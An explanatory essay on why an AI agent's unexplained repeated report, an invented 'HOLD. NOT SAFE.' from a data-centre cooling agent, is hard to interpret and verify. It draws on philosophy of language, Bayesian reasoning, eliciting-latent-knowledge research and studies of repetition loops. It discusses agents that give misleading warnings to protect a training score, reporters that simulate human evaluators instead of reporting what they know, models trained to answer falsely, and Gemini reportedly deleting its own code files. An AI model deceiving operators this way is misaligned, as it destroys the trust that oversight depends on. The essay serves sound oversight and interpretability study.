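# Why an AI system's unexplained reports are hard to interpret and verify

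## What an unexplained report is and what operators need to know about it

An unexplained report is text that an AI system outputs with no explanation of its meaning, and that operators might take as a statement about the system, its task or its surroundings. Operators are the people who are responsible for the running system and must act on its output. Such reports matter more now that companies connect language models, the AI systems that write text, to software and machinery. If a system outputs only a few words during a fault, its operators have to decide what produced the words, what they refer to and whether they are true.

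In an invented example, an AI agent runs the cooling of a data centre. It reads temperatures and pressures and adjusts fan speeds and chilled-water valves, the kind of programmable controls that *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) describes in modern cooling systems. On a hot afternoon, the temperature in one hall starts to rise, and the agent prints "HOLD. NOT SAFE." forty times and nothing else.

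"HOLD" could be an instruction to leave the valves alone because a pipe is leaking and more water would make the leak worse. It could also be a status message meaning that the agent has paused its own adjustments and the hall is no longer safe, in which case the operator should open the valves at once.

How long operators have to respond depends on the equipment. High temperatures can make cooling systems fail faster (Fortune, 2026), so a fault is more likely on the days when the servers most need cooling. Supermicro (2026), a server manufacturer, claims that in liquid-cooled machines a pressure drop of one or two pounds per square inch can cause hardware failure within seconds. The claim deserves some caution because the company offers an automated cooling controller as the remedy. Older air-cooled rooms leave more time. A contributor to NANOG, a mailing list for network engineers, described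 a computer room whose only air conditioner failed several times. Staff brought in a portable cooler and shut down all but a minimal configuration, but the heat kept rising until they had finished. The lasting damage was a modest increase in disk failures over the next couple of months.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its input, called the context, is all the tokens so far, whether a person, a program or the model itself wrote them. The model uses the context to compute a probability for each token that could come next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. Once the software has picked "all" and added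 it to the context, the model computes new probabilities, and the probability of "the" is now 0.77.

The cooling agent writes in the same way. After each "SAFE." the model computes again what is likely to follow, and its input includes the lines it has already written. We can't tell from word-by-word generation how much computation goes into each word, though people sometimes conclude that a model is "just predicting the next word" and that its output therefore means nothing. In a discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* on the forum LessWrong, Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at the AI company Anthropic, called the phrase a popularisation of a technical fact, part of which is that the model generates words one at a time.

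The computation takes place in a neural network, which is made of many layers of arithmetic. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them with stored values and passes the results to the next layer. The stored values are called weights, and training sets them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model has 405 billion parameters, most of them weights, and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The results passed between layers are called activations. They differ for every token and are the nearest thing the model has to a momentary internal state.

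Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes only the context and the activations, not the weights. A strange phrase may therefore come from a tendency that training left in the weights, from something in the recent context, or from both together. An operator can read the context, but the weights and activations are long lists of numbers. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a model performs billions of computations for each word it writes, and developers do not understand how models do most of what they do. Researchers have built tools that translate some activations into readable terms, with mixed reliability.

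### Agents, chains of thought and transcripts

An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The program gives the model instructions and the latest sensor readings. The model writes a command, such as a new valve setting. The program carries it out and adds the result to the model's context, and the cycle repeats. Many current models also write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before an answer or an action.

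The transcript is the stored record of the model's reasoning, its messages, its commands to tools and the results that came back. In the cooling case, it would contain hours of ordinary readings and adjustments, followed by forty identical lines. It would not contain the activations unless someone had arranged to save them. The chain of thought can't replace them, because the model generates it token by token like any other text, and it can omit whatever caused the command.

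Explanations that a model writes after the event have a similar weakness. *LC-Opt* (2025), a test environment for AI control of liquid cooling, includes a trial in which a language model explained the actions of a separately trained controller. Some explanations covered at most the valve on the branch with the highest heat and left out how the controller had distributed its settings. Another correctly identified a branch that was getting little coolant because it produced little heat. An operator who read only the explanations would have had trouble telling which were complete.

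### Interpretation and verification

Interpreting a report means working out what produced it and what, if anything, it refers to. Verifying a report means checking it against evidence that does not depend on the report. The two tasks need different evidence, and an operator can succeed at one without the other.

Suppose the operator searches the transcript and finds that the agent has always written "HOLD" when it kept a pump at its current speed, and "NOT SAFE" when the pressure behind that pump was too high to increase the speed. The operator now knows what the report means, but if the only pressure gauge on that line is the one the agent reads, the operator cannot independently check whether the pressure is too high.

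Conversely, if a thermometer on a separate circuit shows that the hall is ten degrees over its limit, the operator has confirmed that something is unsafe but still does not know what to hold. Past records can help in the same limited way. If the phrase had come before a real cooling fault in nine cases out of ten, the operator would have good reason to treat it as an alarm, even without knowing what it meant to the person or system that first used it.

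### Seven explanations of the phrase

At least seven explanations fit the forty lines, and they call for different responses.

The agent may be in a repetition loop, a state in which text already written makes the model likely to write the same text again. In 2025, Google's model Gemini wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times after failing repeatedly to fix a coding bug, according to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic*. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called it an "annoying infinite looping bug". If the cooling agent is in a loop, the repeated lines add no information to the first, and the operator should stop the agent, run the cooling by hand and restart the agent with a clean context. A reply on Google's developer forum, under the heading *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3*, similarly advises stopping the agent immediately and restating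 the request more strictly. It adds that such loops can begin when the agent meets an unexpected error in its environment, so a loop does not prove that the equipment is fine. Taking away the agent's control is sensible in any case, because Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* (2025) describes a user's screenshot in which Gemini wrote that no one could trust it any longer, and reports that it then deleted the code files it had created.

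Training can also leave a model with a verbal habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to put goblins into their metaphors. ChatGPT's use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The habit came from training an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward signal for that personality scored outputs with creature words higher, and the habit then spread to responses without the personality. If "HOLD. NOT SAFE." is a habit of this kind, it will also appear in transcripts from uneventful days. The operator should look for it there, give it little weight if it is common, and rely on the instruments. Finding the source of the habit is the developer's job. OpenAI clearly saw its pattern in November 2025 but found the cause only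 after launching GPT-5.4, some months later.

The agent may use the words in its report consistently but not in their ordinary sense. For example, "NOT SAFE" might mark any reading outside the range the agent encountered in training, including harmless ones. In that case, the operator should find earlier uses of the phrase, check what the agent did after each, and avoid acting on the ordinary meaning in the meantime.

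Alternatively, the agent may have copied the text. Tool results and messages from other agents enter the model's context, and the model can repeat them without showing where they came from. For example, a pump controller may have returned "HOLD. NOT SAFE." as a fault code. The operator should find where the phrase first appears in the transcript and check that source, whose manual may define it exactly. In a cooling system with several agents, like the one Supermicro describes, the phrase may have passed through more than one of them. If nobody recognises the original source, the text may have come from an intruder.

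The report may be a true alarm. If so, the operator should immediately stop any work on the cooling circuit, get people out of the hall and reduce the load on the servers, because the damage grows while they consider other explanations.

A sincere but false alarm looks the same on the screen. "Sincere" here means only that the text matches the agent's internal estimate, which is wrong, for instance because a sensor has failed. The operator should check the reading against a second instrument, keep the servers running if it shows no danger, and replace the sensor. Until then, the agent should not control anything that depends on that sensor, because the agent's other decisions will rest on the same error.

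Last, the phrase may be a misleading statement, meaning that it does not match the agent's internal estimate. Training could produce this without anyone intending it. For example, if the agent's score in training stopped counting whenever a human took over, a warning that brought in a human would have protected the score. The operator should remove the agent's control, save the transcript, check its recent commands against independent records and stop relying on its other reports. The operator cannot use the instruments to tell a misleading statement from a sincere false alarm, since they may show nothing wrong in either case. Telling them apart takes evidence about the agent's internal state or its behaviour over many occasions.

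More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A real fault may have prompted the first line, and a loop may have produced the other thirty-nine. An operator who recognised the loop and dismissed the message would then miss the fault.

Some steps make sense under most of the seven. Reading independent instruments and saving the transcript take little effort. Moving work to another hall protects the servers if the danger is real, but is an unnecessary expense if it is not. Deciding what to do with the valves is harder. The leaking pipe and the suspended controller call for opposite actions, so no general precaution covers both, and the operator needs to know which one they are facing.

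### Why a human colleague is easier to understand

If a technician had called "Hold, not safe" over the radio, the operator would probably have understood her. The operator would know where she was standing and which valve she had gone to inspect. Linguists call this shared knowledge common ground, and people build it up as they talk. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023)

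 contrasts this careful process with the training of language models, which prepares them to act directly on commands. The cooling agent and its operator share a set of sensor readings and little else.

The operator could also ask the technician, "Hold what?" Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, measured how often each side of a conversation clarifies or follows up. In logs of people talking with chatbots, clarifications made up 6% of the users' turns and 2% of the chatbots', and users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions. Where a human played the assistant, the two sides clarified at similar rates, 3% and 2%. Misunderstandings also tended to continue. The probability that a message signalled one rose from 0.12 to 0.30 when the previous message had signalled one. The logs come from older models, and the human conversations covered somewhat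 different tasks, so the exact ratios may not hold for a current agent. Still, the operator will probably have to start the questioning. The agent's answer will be new text generated from a context that already contains the forty lines, and it may be no better founded than they are.

Finally, the operator knows the technician's record. If she has called a halt three times in ten years and was right each time, the operator will stop before asking why. An agent can build up a record too, but it may not carry over to a new version of the model. OpenAI's goblins became more frequent again in GPT-5.5, which never had the "Nerdy" personality. A phrase that was a dependable warning in last year's model may be just a habit in this year's, and the operator couldn't tell which from the wording.

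## What theory says can be learned from a short, repeated message

Philosophers of language have explained in some detail how a listener works out what a speaker meant from a few words. Their accounts rest on assumptions about the speaker, several of which are doubtful for an AI agent. Probability theory requires less to be assumed, because it treats a message as a symptom that may or may not accompany a fault, but applying it takes numbers that operators seldom have.

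### How listeners fill in a terse remark

In *Meaning*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1957) distinguishes two senses of the word "mean". In the first, spots mean measles only if the patient has measles. In the second, three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor rang by mistake. The second sense requires a speaker who intends to produce some effect in an audience, such as a belief, and who intends the audience to respond partly because they recognise that intention. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene wants the detective to believe something, but has not told the detective anything, because the detective is not meant to recognise the intention behind it.

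The agent's forty lines could have meaning in either sense. If an engineer chose "HOLD. NOT SAFE." as a fault code for a pump controller, the engineer intended the words to communicate something, as a bus company does with its bell. If the lines come from a repetition loop, perhaps nobody intended anything by them, but they may still be a symptom of the agent's condition or the equipment's, and we could learn from them as a doctor learns from a patient's spots.

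Grice says that when a speaker's words leave their intention open, we look for the reading that fits the speaker's obvious purpose. For example, if a man at a fire calls for a "pump", we understand that he does not want a bicycle pump. This works less well in the cooling case, because both readings, the leaking pipe and the paused agent, fit the agent's purpose of protecting the equipment equally well.

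Grice's later theory explains how listeners fill in what a speaker leaves out. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) proposes that people in conversation expect each other to contribute what their shared purpose requires at that point. He calls this the cooperative principle. Under its more specific rules, or maxims, speakers should give enough information and no more, avoid saying what they believe is false or lack evidence for, be relevant, and be clear and brief. Suppose a colleague says of a mutual friend who works in a bank that "he hasn't been to prison yet". Taken literally, the remark is barely relevant, so the listener looks for a meaning that would make it relevant, such as a hint that the friend is tempted to steal. Grice calls this inferred meaning an implicature.

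The same reasoning helps the operator understand the technician on the radio. When she says only "Hold, not safe", he assumes that she has said as much as he needs, so "Hold" must refer to whatever he was about to do. If she repeated the message several times, he would take it as urgent, because she would obviously be breaking the rule about brevity and must have a reason.

For Grice, that kind of inference requires the listener to suppose that the speaker could have followed the rule, was not caught between two rules, was still cooperating and was not trying to mislead. An agent in a repetition loop fails the first condition because it could not have been brief, so forty lines from it indicate no more urgency than one. The shortness of the message is ambiguous too. A cooperative agent that had detected a problem but could not locate it would be right to write only "NOT SAFE", because anything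 more specific would go beyond its evidence.

Grice says we can expect speakers to cooperate because they learn these habits in childhood and because telling the truth is easier than inventing lies. He admits this answer is dull, and he wanted to show that the habits are also rational, but was not certain that he could. A language model learns from text by people who mostly had such habits, so its everyday output looks cooperative. This is only weak reason to expect cooperation during a fault, when the output has already stopped looking like everyday output.

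Listeners also rely on context more than they notice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies that she has to work, which implies that she is not going. If he had asked what she was doing that day, the same reply would have implied only that she was going to work. The cooling agent's lines are not replies to a question, so the operator lacks the kind of clue that shows what Barb meant.

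### Interpreting a speaker without a shared language

Grice's listener shares a language with the speaker. In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist without that advantage, translating an unknown language from scratch, which he called radical translation. A rabbit runs past and a local speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist can try out the word on later occasions and note when speakers agree. But whenever a rabbit is present, so are the parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. The speakers' agreement therefore doesn't show which of these the word means. Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers were disposed to say and do.

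An operator who searches the transcript for earlier uses of "HOLD" is in much the same position as the linguist. Suppose the word appears 30 times, and each time the agent kept a pump at its current speed and left the valves alone. "HOLD" may describe the pump or the valves, and another occasion of the same kind would not show which. Engineers could separate the two readings by running a copy of the agent on simulated data in which the pump speed stays constant and the valves have to move. Quine would point out that other readings remain, but the operator can ignore most of them because they call for the same action. For example, the operator would respond the same way whether "NOT SAFE" refers to a pump or to a brief stage in a pump's existence.

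Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, asked in *Radical Interpretation* (1973) how an interpreter could get started. A listener who knew either what a speaker believed or what the speaker's words meant could work out the other, but at the beginning the listener knows neither. Davidson's solution, now known as the principle of charity, is to assume that the speaker is right about most things and choose the meanings that make this so.

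Charity gives a sensible reading of the transcript. If 28 of 30 uses of "NOT SAFE" came when the pressure was above 4 bar, the operator should read the phrase as "pressure above 4 bar" and count the other two as errors. But the operator can't then cite those 28 cases as proof that the agent is reliable, because he or she chose the meaning that made them true. One remedy is to use half of the record to find the meaning and the other half to test it.

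Charity can also hide a consistent error. If the agent's pressure sensor had always read one bar too high, an interpreter comparing the phrase with an accurate gauge would decide that it meant "pressure above 3 bar" rather than "above 4 bar", and would never suspect the sensor. Davidson also meant the principle for a speaker's whole language, in which thousands of sentences constrain one another. If the agent first wrote "HOLD. NOT SAFE." on the day of the fault, an interpreter has almost no evidence of what it meant except the words' ordinary English meaning.

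### The octopus and the bear

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) uses a thought experiment to question whether ordinary English is any guide to what a language model's output means. The paper defines meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey. A system trained only to predict text has access to the expressions but not the intents, so the paper argues that it cannot learn meaning from any amount of text.

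"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that after similar messages, and A may well be satisfied. Then an angry bear chases A, who has picked up some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what her words refer to and cannot help.

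Bender and Koller described the same emergency to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" They conclude that the octopus's earlier messages seemed meaningful only because A assumed that whoever produces English sentences has something to communicate, and supplied the meaning herself.

A common reply is that enough text about bears, sticks and rope would teach the octopus how these things behave, so it could give good advice even if it couldn't recognise a bear. Bender and Koller anticipated this reply and rejected it. They argue that people constantly form new intents about a changing world, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. Critics dispute the assumption that the octopus memorises replies rather than working them out from general patterns. The story itself can't settle this disagreement. *To Dissect an Octopus*,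 an essay on the debate, describes the scenarios as inviting readers to reject the idea that the octopus could pass, but readers can disagree. GPT-2's answer is poor evidence about today's much more capable models.

Another reply is that if meaning is defined as a relation to something outside language, it is unsurprising that language alone does not contain it. Bender and Koller call this a working definition and accept that a system could learn some meaning from text combined with photographs, records of successful interaction, or program code that includes its own tests. Developers now train many models on images and human ratings, and agents receive the results of their own commands. The strict argument therefore does not apply to most current agents, including one that adjusts a valve and reads the new pressure.

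The warning about A still applies to the operator, who will tend to read "HOLD" as a technician would have meant it, perhaps without noticing. The cooling hall's equivalent of the bear would be a fault unlike any in the agent's training or the site's records, such as a leak in a newly fitted type of pipe. The agent might then write whatever had followed similar readings in the past. Bender and Koller add that even when a listener correctly identifies a speaker's intent, the statement may be false, because the speaker can be mistaken or dishonest.

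### What one message is worth as evidence

An operator can ask how often a message coincides with a fault without deciding what the message means. Suppose that a fault is present in 1 hour of every 1,000, and that the message appears in 95% of faulty hours and 1% of sound ones. Over 100,000 hours, the message would appear in 95 of the 100 faulty hours and 999 of the 99,900 sound ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 hours with a message, or 8.7%, would have a fault. This share of alarms that are true is called the positive predictive value.

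Bayes' rule gives the same result in general form. The probability of a fault and a message together is P(message | fault) × P(fault), where the vertical bar means "given". It is also P(fault | message) × P(message). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(message) gives:

P(fault | message) = P(message | fault) × P(fault) ÷ P(message)

Messages occur in faulty hours and in sound ones, so P(message) is the sum of the two cases:

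P(message) = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.01094

The probability that a message reflects a real fault is 0.00095 ÷ 0.01094, or 8.7%. It is low because faulty hours are so rare that even a 1% false alarm rate produces about ten times as many messages as the faults do.

Several pieces of evidence are easier to combine using odds. The odds of a fault before any message are 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if there is a fault divided by its probability if there is none. The message has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.01 = 95. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 95 to 999, which is again a probability of 8.7%.

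The absence of the message is also evidence. The agent doesn't send it in 5% of faulty hours and 99% of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.05, so only about one in 20,000 hours without the message has a fault.

### Repeats and second instruments

A second message could raise the probability a great deal or not at all, depending on why it appeared. If it is independent of the first given the true state of the equipment, its likelihood ratio is 95 again, and the odds become 95 × 95 to 999, or about 9 to 1. Two good alarms will usually sound together because the same fault sets off both. They are still independent in this sense if, among the hours when the equipment is faulty, the first alarm makes the second no more likely, and the same holds among the hours when it is working.

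If instead the second line appears only because the first is already in the model's context, it would have appeared whether or not there was a fault. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability of a fault does not change. Experiments show that language models are more likely to repeat text that has already been repeated, so an operator should suspect this case first.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio of the added evidence | Probability of a fault |
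|---|---|---|
| No information yet | – | 0.1% |
| One message | 95 | 8.7% |
| A second message, independent given the true state | 95 | 90% |
| A second message caused only by the first | 1 | 8.7% |
| One message and a separate gauge | 20 | 66% |

Treating all forty lines as independent would give odds of about 10<sup>76</sup> to 1 that there is a fault, which is more certainty than any thermometer could provide. Real repeats may be only partly independent. If a second line follows the first in 95% of faulty hours and in half of the sound ones, its likelihood ratio is 1.9 and the probability of a fault rises to 15%.

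The separate gauge in the table has a likelihood ratio of 20, which it would have if it read high in 80% of faulty hours and 4% of sound ones. Although the gauge is a much weaker indicator than the message, a high reading raises the probability of a fault from 8.7% to 66%, while thirty-nine copied lines leave it unchanged. This calculation requires that the gauge and the agent not share a sensor, since otherwise the operator may count one error twice.

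### Which numbers an operator has

The false-alarm rate is the easiest number to estimate, since most hours are sound and their transcripts exist. If the phrase is absent from 3,000 sound hours, its true rate in such hours is probably below 0.1%. The rate is worth checking because the result depends heavily on it. If it were 0.1% instead of 1%, a single message would mean a 49% chance of a fault.

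The share of faults that produce the message is harder to estimate because faults are rare. Even if an operator has seen five faults and all of them produced the message, the true share could still be as low as about 55%. This number matters less, though. At 55%, the probability of a fault after one message is 5% instead of 8.7%. If a phrase has never appeared before, the operator has no estimate, and knowing that it never appeared while the system was sound doesn't help if it didn't appear during past faults either.

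The base rate of 1 hour in 1,000 may also be wrong for a hot afternoon, because it is an average over the year and cooling faults are more likely on hot days. If the rate on a hot afternoon is 1 in 100, one message raises the probability of a fault to 49%. The operator in the cooling example has also seen the hall's temperature rising, and should take that into account before considering the message. If the agent was reacting to the same rise, the operator should not count it twice.

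Operators almost never know how far the repeated lines depend on one another. An ordinary transcript can't show whether the fortieth line would have appeared without the thirty-nine before it. To find out, engineers would have to run the same model on the same readings with the earlier lines removed, under both faulty and sound conditions.

A message can justify action even when a fault is unlikely. If moving work to another hall costs one unit and reliably prevents a loss of fifty, the move is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 2%. The operator should therefore act on a single message at 8.7%, while expecting to find no fault about ten times out of eleven. Operators who often respond to false alarms may stop responding, a problem known in control rooms long before AI.

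### Whether the agent reports what it knows

So far the calculation has treated the message as a symptom. An operator would rather have the agent's own best estimate, especially if the agent has noticed something the instruments don't show. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why training may fail to produce such an estimate.

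Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or put a picture in front of the camera. The predictor has to account for such tampering to forecast the video correctly, so in some sense it has the information, but a person watching the video would see a diamond and be satisfied. The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases where people can be sure of the answer.

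Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, looks up what the predictor has computed and puts it into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every position in the building, the translator checks whether any position inside the vault contains the diamond. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions alone. The two give the same answer on cases that people judge correctly. They differ when the video is misleading, which is when the developers need the answer. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

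Suppose the cooling agent learned to write "NOT SAFE" from cases that engineers had labelled by looking at the dashboard. It may have learned to write the phrase when its own estimate shows danger, or when an engineer looking at the dashboard would think there was danger. If a hidden leak left the dashboard normal, only the first kind of agent would give a warning. If a sensor were stuck, the second kind might raise an alarm even though its own estimate showed no danger. Once the operator has read the dashboard, a message from an agent that perfectly simulates the engineers has a likelihood ratio of 1 in the earlier calculation.

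#### Proposed answers and objections

Christiano and colleagues test each proposal by looking for any plausible case in which it fails. Several proposals are meant to improve the training data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result using inside knowledge. That would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts. Such a reporter would recognise every trick a person might devise but miss one that relied on physics unknown to humans. AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, but training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire such knowledge than anything resembling science, so people could fall behind. People could instead adopt the best predictive model directly, but it might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and they would no longer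 know how to label the answers.

Other proposals add a penalty during training so that the translator scores better than the simulator even when their answers are identical. Penalising complexity should work when the predictor is small, because the translator needs only a kind of dictionary, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary grows with the predictor and the model of human reasoning doesn't, so the penalty favours the simulator once the predictor is large enough. Penalising computation looks better, since the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. It fails if imitating the human reasoning needed for the training questions takes little computation, and Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a clever choice of questions could prevent this.

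They also consider penalising a reporter for relying on the last things that the predictor computes, such as the finished video. The counterexample is a thief who first fixes the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and decides later whether to steal it. What people will believe is then settled before the diamond's fate, so a reporter can answer "safe" without using the predictor's last computations. Another proposal is to penalise reporters that would work with many different predictors. This favours the translator, which depends on the details of one predictor, but a simulator can avoid the penalty by checking which predictor it has and producing nonsense for all the others.

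The last of these proposals compares answers across many similar situations. A reporter that admits to tampering where people could detect it, but denies it in a nearly identical case where they couldn't, is probably a simulator. A more elaborate simulator could keep its answers consistent, though Christiano and colleagues say their argument for this is far from watertight. Christiano still gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

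*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on one large class of methods. The paper defines an honest answer as the one that the agent's own model of the world makes most probable, and considers an evaluator who rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn the pattern in them, every fully capable agent ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in a situation outside it, training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, provided that the method does not favor any among agents that perform equally well.

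The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that honesty can't be guaranteed, but not how likely the bad outcome is. The proof also assumes that questions refer unambiguously to something both sides have a concept for. "HOLD. NOT SAFE." does not meet that condition, so an operator might not know what the report was about even if the agent was honest.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a possible way around the limit. During training, developers would tell a model how good the oversight is, which would range from poor to good. In use, they would ask it for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. No ideal evaluator takes part in the training, so the method depends on the model extrapolating correctly from imperfect ones. If developers judge the model only by its answers, the result of Friedl and colleagues is a reason not to assume the method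 will succeed.

The theorem does not cover methods that look inside the model. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models that researchers trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, could usually recover the correct answer from the middle layers even when the output was false. The researchers could tell when a probe had succeeded because they had planted the errors and knew the right answers. An operator with an unfamiliar fault does not have those answers to check a probe against.

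## Experiments and cases on why language models repeat themselves

When a model writes the same line forty times, how much an operator can learn from those lines depends on why the model repeated itself. Researchers have measured how each copy of a sentence changes the probability of another copy, and they have found several different causes of loops that look the same.

### How one copy leads to the next

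People almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. In Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words, the rate is about 0.02%. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) investigates why a model trained on those articles repeated itself far more often. Given the start of a passage about a lunar crater, the model wrote that the South Crater was on the southern edge of the northern highlands, then wrote the same sentence over and over. It was using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token instead of picking one at random.

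They explain their method with the sentence "I love oranges." Many words could follow "I love", and the model gives "oranges" some probability. If the context is "I love oranges. I love", that probability usually goes up. Researchers can paste the sentence into the context once, ten times or a hundred times, add "I love", and read off the probability of "oranges" each time. The model doesn't have to generate anything, so the measurement isolates the effect of each extra copy.

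The oranges are an illustration, but Xu and colleagues averaged their measurements over three sets of 1,000 sentences, one from books, one from Wikipedia and one made of randomly chosen words. They repeated each sentence 100 times in the context of a model with 750 million parameters. In all three sets, after a single copy, more than 90% of the tokens had a higher probability than they had the first time. With further copies, the average probability and the share of tokens that were the model's top choice both kept rising and then levelled off. That share matters because greedy decoding always picks the top choice.

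Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. A loop can start when the model writes a fairly probable sentence. That sentence is now part of the context, which makes the model more likely to write it again. Each new copy makes another more probable, so the loop gets harder to leave the longer it goes on. If the chance of another copy is 50% each time, the loop will last for one more copy on average, compared with 99 more if the chance is 99%.

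The random strings of words also became more probable with repetition, so the effect does not require text that makes sense. The probability of ordinary sentences rose faster and reached a higher level, and it rose most for sentences that were already probable at the start. The measurements did not depend on whether a sentence was true. Either a correct warning or a meaningless one could start a loop this way.

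Xu and colleagues also greatly reduced the model's repetition by training it further on artificially repeated sentences, with a penalty that pushed the probability of each copy towards half that of the previous one. The model still predicted ordinary text about as well as before. Their model was small and had not been trained as an assistant. Looping became less severe as developers built larger models with better training data, but it returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought.

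### Different mechanisms behind the same words

If self-reinforcement were the whole explanation, all loops would look alike inside the model. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, tested this on Pythia, a family of small models built for research. They cut 16,000 sentences off after 50 characters and had a 1.4-billion-parameter model continue each one by greedy decoding. The model fell into a loop in 82% of cases. For each loop, they wrote a second prompt containing only the looping text, pasted in twice. Both prompts led to exactly the same output, so any difference had to be in how the model produced it.

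After ordinary text, the model gave the looping words a high probability from the first cycle, but after the pasted copies, the probability started low and rose steeply around the second cycle. The two probabilities had converged by the later cycles.

The attention heads, which determine how strongly each earlier token influences the current one, also differed. Two heads supported the loop in both conditions, but after ordinary text they reached full strength only once the text contained two copies. Other heads were active in just one condition. After ordinary text, many heads each promoted repetition slightly. After the pasted copies, a few promoted it strongly and some opposed it. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that one process can start a loop and then trigger a second, which copies whatever has appeared twice. The first and fortieth lines of a loop could therefore have different causes even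 though they are identical.

The evidence comes from models much smaller than current commercial models. The two conditions looked more alike in the smallest Pythia model. For the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, the researchers had to reduce the numerical precision, which makes the results on attention heads less reliable.

In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) intervened on features, which are patterns that a separate tool picks out from a model's activations. In the layers that contributed most to repetition, they amplified one feature at a time and scored how many words in the output occurred more than once. They classed a feature as a repetition feature if the score reached 0.4. They then amplified or switched off all the repetition features in a layer together, with the following results.

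| Model and layer | Type of question | Unchanged | Other features amplified | Repetition features amplified | Repetition features switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small, layer 9 | Asks for a list | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| GPT2-small, layer 9 | Simple factual | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | Asks for a list | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | Simple factual | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
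| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29 | Asks for a list | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29 | Simple factual | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

Switching the features off lowered the repetition score, clearly in GPT2-small and Llama but only slightly in Gemma. This drop is better evidence than the rise after amplification, because the researchers had selected these features for raising the score. On simple questions there was little repetition to remove, and switching the features off changed almost nothing. The score also includes harmless repeats of common words. The experiment shows that some features influence repetition in general. If engineers found the same features active during the cooling agent's forty lines, they would know something about what kept the loop going, but not what started it.

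Very long repetition also affects how a model processes text. In many models, the first token of the context receives far more attention than its content justifies. Researchers call such a token an attention sink and believe it helps the model write fluently by absorbing attention that isn't needed elsewhere. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced how this works in LLaMa-2 and found similar patterns in three other models. The first attention layer marks the opening token. In a later layer, a single neuron reacts to the mark by adding very large values to that token's activations, and the layers after that attend heavily to the token.

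A long run of one repeated word disturbs this process. Attention mixes information from all the earlier tokens, so the repeats gradually crowd out the text before them. If attention were spread evenly, twenty tokens of earlier text would receive half of it after twenty repeats and less than 4% after five hundred. The first layer then processes the last repeat much as it would a single word at the start of a text, and marks it as an opening token. Yona and colleagues prove that the two become indistinguishable as the run grows without limit, and show them converging in LLaMa-2 over 500 repeats of words such as "cat" and "dog". With many false sinks in its context, the model stops repeating the word and writes unrelated text.

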